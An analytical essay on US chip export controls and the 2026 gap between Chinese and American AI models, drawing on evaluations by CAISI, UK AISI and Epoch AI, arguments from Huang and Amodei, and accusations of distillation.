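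A founder raising money to buy chips has a reason to say he lacks chips. The 2024 remark is better evidence in that respect, since Liang said in the same interview that he had no plans to raise money. But in a transcript of the investor meeting, also unconfirmed and published in translation by The Low Down (2026), Liang says that the gap in the later stages of training is mainly in high-quality labelled data, and that neither money nor chips limits how fast DeepSeek can close it.

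Some of Liang's remarks help the opponents. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had achieved results comparable to its American rivals' with about a twentieth of their compute. In the transcript, Liang says that American companies don't develop the ability to keep costs down because they don't have to. So the chip shortage may have both held DeepSeek back and made it more efficient. Liang, who has experienced both effects, would evidently rather have the chips, but the two sides disagree about which effect is larger.

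### Huang's case against the controls

In May 2025, at the Computex trade show in Taiwan, Huang called the controls "a failure". In a session transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025), he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. He added that Chinese researchers had carried on with weaker Nvidia chips or local ones, and that the controls had given Chinese chip companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. He guessed that the Chinese market would be worth $50 billion in 2026.

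Huang was pleased that DeepSeek had built its models on Nvidia chips. Programmers who write for Nvidia's hardware use its software platform, CUDA, so their work runs best on Nvidia chips elsewhere too. He said half the world's AI researchers were in China, and he wanted them to keep using CUDA.

By October 2025, Jensen Huang put Nvidia's market share in China at zero, according to *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025). Washington was only partly responsible, since Beijing had also been discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

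Huang made his case at greater length in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. Patel asked whether it would be dangerous for China to have the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute, which China already had. China also had plenty of electricity, so it could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He argued that most progress in AI had come from better algorithms, which made China's researchers a bigger advantage than its hardware.

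Patel objected that, by some estimates, China could produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. With less compute, it would train such a model later and run fewer copies, giving American companies time to fix their software. Huang accepted part of this. "We should always be first and we should always have more," he said, and he wanted Nvidia's newest chips to go to American companies. But he thought China had already passed the threshold that worried Patel. When Patel asked how building on American technology would stop China from launching cyberattacks, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way".

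This weakens Huang's case on security, though not on trade. If China has all the compute it needs, selling it more does little harm, but it is hard for him to argue both that the extra chips make no difference and that Chinese companies would pay $50 billion a year for them. His stronger argument was a long-run warning that if Chinese developers optimised their free models for Huawei's chips, customers in Asia, Africa and the Middle East would have a reason to buy those chips too.

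David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, made a similar argument for selling the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip. He said the sales could keep Huawei from taking the whole Chinese market and using the revenue to compete abroad. The introductory note to *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* (Hashim, 2025) attributes Trump's decision that August partly to Sacks's influence.

The Straits Times reported that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, during an inquiry involving a customer suspected of diverting chips to China (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom*, 2026).

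### Would Beijing have backed Huawei anyway?

Supporters of the controls reply that China wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does. The Chinese government set targets for domestic chip production in 2015, seven years before the first rule. When the United States offered the H200, Beijing held back its own companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April 2026 that Nvidia had still sold none of the chips to China because Beijing would not let companies buy them, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* (2026). Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of Hopper chips there later that year. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors.

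DeepSeek's purchases fit this explanation. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors that he was buying from Huawei mainly to support a domestic supply of hardware, and that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that he also made training on Chinese chips a priority and expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

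Huang told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. Nine days later DeepSeek released V4, which it had optimised to run on Huawei's chips. McGuire noted that DeepSeek reportedly did this at Beijing's direction.

Still, Nvidia had 95 per cent of the market after years of Chinese industrial policy. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to do what their government had been urging. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who supports the controls, conceded this in January 2025, saying that the United States had "paid the price" by putting China on alert and encouraging suppliers to avoid American parts (Fortune, 2025). She saw this as a reason to enforce the controls properly, since lifting them would not undo the damage.

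Repeated changes to the rules probably make it worse. In the state-run Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, complained that Washington eases the controls "for a while, then revokes the licenses". A company that expects this will pay to adapt its software to Chinese chips even while it can buy Nvidia's. Chen Jing, another analyst quoted there, thought that stocks of H20s and H200s could sustain Chinese companies' current operations for six to twelve months, but that training the next generation of models would be harder.

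The argument that lost sales fund Huawei also depends on whether Huawei can make more chips. According to the minutes of Liang's meeting, production capacity is Huawei's main constraint. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, an extra Nvidia chip adds to China's compute today and takes little business from Huawei. Over a longer period, Huawei can spend its profits on expansion, which makes the effect Huang described more plausible. The lost sales have not left Nvidia short of money, either. Huang's estimate for the whole Chinese market in 2026 was less than half of what Nvidia later earned worldwide in a single quarter of that year.

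Whether the controls make sense therefore depends largely on which years matter. In a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but called that "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to end by 2030. Someone who expects the contest to last decades has more reason to worry about Nvidia's market share.

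### Adoption and the best model

Michael Horowitz, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the debate is too focused on who has the best model. After V4's release, he argued that countries gain wealth and military power from AI by using it widely, and that a good-enough model may be sufficient for that. V4 was free to download and at least four times cheaper than its American competitors. He thought this would matter most in poorer countries, where many customers can't afford the best models. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, has likewise emphasised Beijing's interest in spreading AI through the economy, including its factories.

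Horowitz pointed out that Chinese models had more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. But the best American models are not available to download, so the count leaves out most of their use. McGuire countered that V4's price hardly mattered while DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve it. That is true of DeepSeek's own service, but anyone else with enough chips can run V4, so a customer in Brazil or Kenya could rent it from a local company.

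Chips matter for adoption too, since a model needs compute for every answer it gives. The controls could slow the use of AI inside China even if they didn't affect the quality of Chinese models. They do much less to stop Chinese models from spreading to countries that can buy Nvidia's chips.

### Could a lead of months become decisive?

Amodei argued that even a seven-month lead might grow, because AI systems can eventually help to build better AI systems, and the first country to have such systems could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

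Suppose an American company is seven months ahead and builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. When a Chinese rival builds an equally good model seven months later, the American company has made fourteen months' worth of progress at the old speed. If the rival's research then doubles in speed too, it stays seven months behind, but the difference in capability is twice as large. The lag grows if the rival gets a smaller speed-up, which is likely if it has fewer chips for running AI researchers and their experiments.

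Amodei also wanted a lead for safety reasons. He told Schneider that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. The same six months would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead.

However, followers have copied quickly so far. DeepSeek came close to o1 within months although OpenAI had not published its method. Liang said in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection, though he added that copying takes time and money. American companies also accuse DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Copying would be harder if the leader kept its best model for internal research, because followers would have no public outputs to learn from. In the unconfirmed transcript, Liang describes the same ambition for DeepSeek, saying its next model should first of all help the company build the one after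 it.

Evidence from late 2026 conflicts on whether the speed-up has begun. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. In late November, however, The News International reported an interview in which the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

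On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published much earlier dates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. DeepMind's figures are more direct, but they cover a different company and cannot rule out a speed-up elsewhere.

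### What each side should expect

If supporters of the controls are right, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen as Chinese developers' older chips fall further behind the ones American companies are installing. The gap should be largest where compute matters most, such as training very large models and serving many users. It should narrow when Washington approves more sales or smugglers get more chips through. If Huang was right, the gap should stay small or shrink, while Chinese developers move their training to Huawei's chips and foreign customers follow.

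Horowitz's argument implies that Chinese models can gain users abroad even if the gap grows. If AI is speeding up AI research, the difference in capability should increase even while the lag in months stays the same. A steady lag would be the hardest result to interpret, because supporters could blame smuggling and generous licences, and opponents could say the controls had made no difference.

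## How far behind are Chinese models now, and what sets the distance?

In 2026 most broad tests put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Individual estimates vary much more. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the lag at two to three months, while the unconfirmed minutes of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors put it at 12 to 18 months. Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things.

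### Counting the lag in months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. Since 2023 every model at the top of that index has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The shortest gap was four months and the longest 14.

In a second analysis, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have lagged by an average of four months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so a gap of 8 points can correspond to a lag of four months or to one more than twice as long.

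The measured gap depends on which US model is used for comparison, because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November, about 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind if measured from GPT-5, which it had overtaken, or five months behind if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, which still scored higher. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines. This avoids choosing between the two models, but it can hide a sudden change.

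### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4

In its own paper, DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the best models. CAISI tested the larger version, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and put it eight months behind, about level with GPT-5.

CAISI used a statistical method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with some level of ability and each task as a question with some level of difficulty:

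chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4's odds of solving a given task (3^2.3 ≈ 12.5). If V4 had a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance. If V4 had a 10 per cent chance, GPT-5.5 would have about a 58 per cent chance.

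The gap was much larger on some tests than on others.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 (%) | V4 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | competition maths | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | competition maths | 99 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition maths | 100 | 97 |
| FrontierScience | expert-level science | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 96 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 81 | 74 |
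| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles (held out) | 79 | 46 |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language (held out) | 78 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71 | 32 |

The questions on a held-out test are not public, so developers can't train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, or keep adjusting it until its score improves. V4 did far worse on both held-out tests than on most of the public ones, which suggests that its public scores overstate its general ability. But it also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. The three tests with large gaps are also among those on which GPT-5.5 has the most room to improve. On the maths tests, both models score near 100 per cent, so no large gap could appear.

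CAISI's method is open to reasonable objections. The eight-month figure depends heavily on those three tests. CAISI built two of them, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench. CAISI also gives each of the five subjects equal weight, so hacking and abstract puzzles make up two fifths of the result. Different subjects would give a different lag. All the models ran with the same agent software and length limits, which may suit some models better than others.

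On the other hand, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. It ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for errors. When it later tested GLM-5.2, from Beijing's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), it used Z.ai's own prompt for the maths problems. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without that prompt.

CAISI also belongs to the department that runs the export controls, and its parent agency, NIST, says part of CAISI's job is to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Its findings therefore need outside confirmation, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides some. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at narrow hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the model's hacking skills. In longer simulated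 attacks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months.

### Gaps of 3 per cent

Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the gap as having "effectively closed". As of March, the best American model led by 2.7 per cent on a ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. The ratings were 1,503 and 1,464, a difference of 39 points. On this kind of scale, that means people prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time:

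1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) = 0.56

The 56 per cent is informative, but the 2.7 per cent is not, because the rating scale has no natural zero. If the website subtracted 1,000 from every rating, people's votes and the 39-point difference would stay the same, but the gap would become 8.4 per cent. Votes also measure which answer people like, and on an easy request two models of very different ability may both give a good one.

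Estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, show the gap narrowing even faster. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives the gap as 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, reported that Bloomberg's estimate had fallen to about 3 per cent by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

Such a percentage is hard to turn into a time lag because the gap between the same two models varies by benchmark. In CAISI's results, V4 scored 3 per cent lower than GPT-5.5 on OTIS-AIME and 44 per cent lower on PortBench.

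### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models use software tools to carry out programming tasks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence said K3's arrival "highlights that Zhipu’s success was not a one-off".

A week later the British and American government testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and asks it to build working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control of the target program for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

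The second test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models.

The testers called these results preliminary, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off some safeguards on the American models, so the results compare Kimi K3 with what those models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Even so, the gap is too large for small testing errors to explain. Kimi K3 had come much closer to the American models in coding than in hacking.

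The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason. American companies block many requests for help with attacks, so a developer that learned from their models would have few examples to copy. Moonshot may also have put less effort into security, which is a smaller market than programming.

Z.ai did better with GLM-5.3, released on 14 August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, found that it could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had first announced this ability with Claude Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3's release, though this doesn't mean the two models are equally good. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack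 scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders.

Most of these comparisons cover only released models, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected security teams. It scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July tests, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5, so counting only public models would have understated the American lead. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that they tend to release new ones faster. If so, the gap between the companies' internal models is probably larger than the gap between their public ones.

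### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

Several measures fell during 2026.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall ability | 8 months (V4, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
| UK AISI, cyber skills of open-weight models | 6–10 months (January–September 2025) | 4–7 months (June 2026) |
| Epoch AI | 7 months (Chinese models since 2023) | 4 months (open-weight models since January 2026) |
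| Bloomberg Intelligence | 9 per cent (May 2026) | 3 per cent (after September 2026) |

The British figures are the best evidence that the gap has narrowed, because the same institute measured the same kind of skill both times. CAISI's two results are harder to compare because its July report left out abstract puzzles, one of V4's weakest subjects, which alone could have shortened the measured lag. I also expect the lag to vary somewhat from month to month as each country's developers release new models.

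In late November, however, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month lag, citing the export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That is a forecast, and the measurements so far show neither the widening that supporters of the controls predicted nor a steady narrowing. R1 came out just over four months after o1-preview, so a four-month lag in 2026 would be a return to an earlier low.

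### What keeps Chinese developers close

Chinese developers get a lot out of the compute they have. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which scored slightly higher. It is also less than an eightieth of its estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released six months before Kimi K2.5 and which scored slightly lower. Epoch calls the two American estimates speculative, but they would have to be many times too high to remove the difference.

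Superior engineering explains only some of this, because a follower knows which methods have worked and can skip many of the failed experiments that the leader had to pay for. The savings still reach customers. CAISI found V4 cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more.

Z.ai also has a reason to concentrate on the tests that people watch. Interconnects notes that public rankings directly affect the company's share price. Concentrating on them could make its models look closer to the frontier than they are. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent.

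Chinese companies still have many Nvidia chips. They bought H800s and H20s while these were legal, and they bought licensed Hopper chips as recently as autumn 2026. Smugglers have supplied others. In 2025 a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty after illegally exporting, or trying to export, H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips.

The accusation that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells is less certain. It comes from US officials. Liang's reported remark to investors about buying non-compliant chips makes it more plausible, but neither that remark nor one smuggler's guilty plea establishes which chips DeepSeek used to train V4.

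The House Select Committee on the CCP says Chinese developers depend on foreign cloud computing because China's own chips are weaker. Renting chips abroad was mostly legal until the new rule on foreign data centres in November 2026. The rule is too recent to have affected any of the measurements above, but if rented chips were important, its effect should appear in Chinese models trained in 2027.

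### How much does distillation explain?

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering good answers through reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distil their own models, and DeepSeek used its own to make most of the 800,000 examples for R1's later training. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use.

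In February 2026 Anthropic said it had found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. The count covers three companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, though people sometimes attribute all of it to DeepSeek. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1 per cent of the total, and about 13 million to MiniMax.

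Even 150,000 good answers could be useful, since R1's set had only about five times as many examples. But they could not replace the trillions of words that a base model needs. Anthropic's count is evidence of access, but it doesn't measure how much the Chinese models improved. Anthropic has the account records, but it also competes with the companies it accused.

In September, US federal agencies made the broader accusation that six Chinese companies had trained on American models, according to Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026). The article also reports analysts' view that this is not the only explanation for the narrowing gap. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes such training as a Chinese campaign to make up for a growing shortage of compute.

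GLM-5.3 provides some support for those analysts. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai would have had little chance to collect its answers, yet GLM-5.3 gained a similar kind of ability within months. But Z.ai could have learned from other American models. Distillation probably shortens the lag, especially for skills that a model can learn from written answers, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many months it saves.

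### What holds Chinese developers back

The clearest sign of a chip shortage comes from DeepSeek, which opened V4 Pro to all users on release but said that a lack of high-end compute severely limited how many requests it could handle. Its smaller models are easier to supply. V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, and processed about 85 trillion tokens there in the 30 days to early October. DeepSeek can evidently attract many users with a cheap model, but the shortage matters more for the large models that compete with the leading American ones.

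Money is another limit. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan attributed Chinese developers' lack of compute to limited capital as well as export controls, particularly for start-ups. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. But its market value has risen about tenfold, to $65 billion, since it went public in January 2026. It should now find it easier to raise money, but that will not help it buy chips that the US government refuses to license.

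Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. In June testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. He said Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Feith supports the controls, but Chinese experts describe some of the same problems. Tang Jie of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China still had to catch up in high-end chips. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, said developers lose time adapting models to domestic chips, which often use different software.

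Huawei's chips already work for inference, and DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on them. Pretraining is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together on one model for weeks, and a slow connection or a faulty chip can delay all of them.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's chips, could not complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers in its office, and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. Liang now wants to try again with Huawei's newer chips. Nobody has yet shown that Huawei's chips can pretrain a frontier model.
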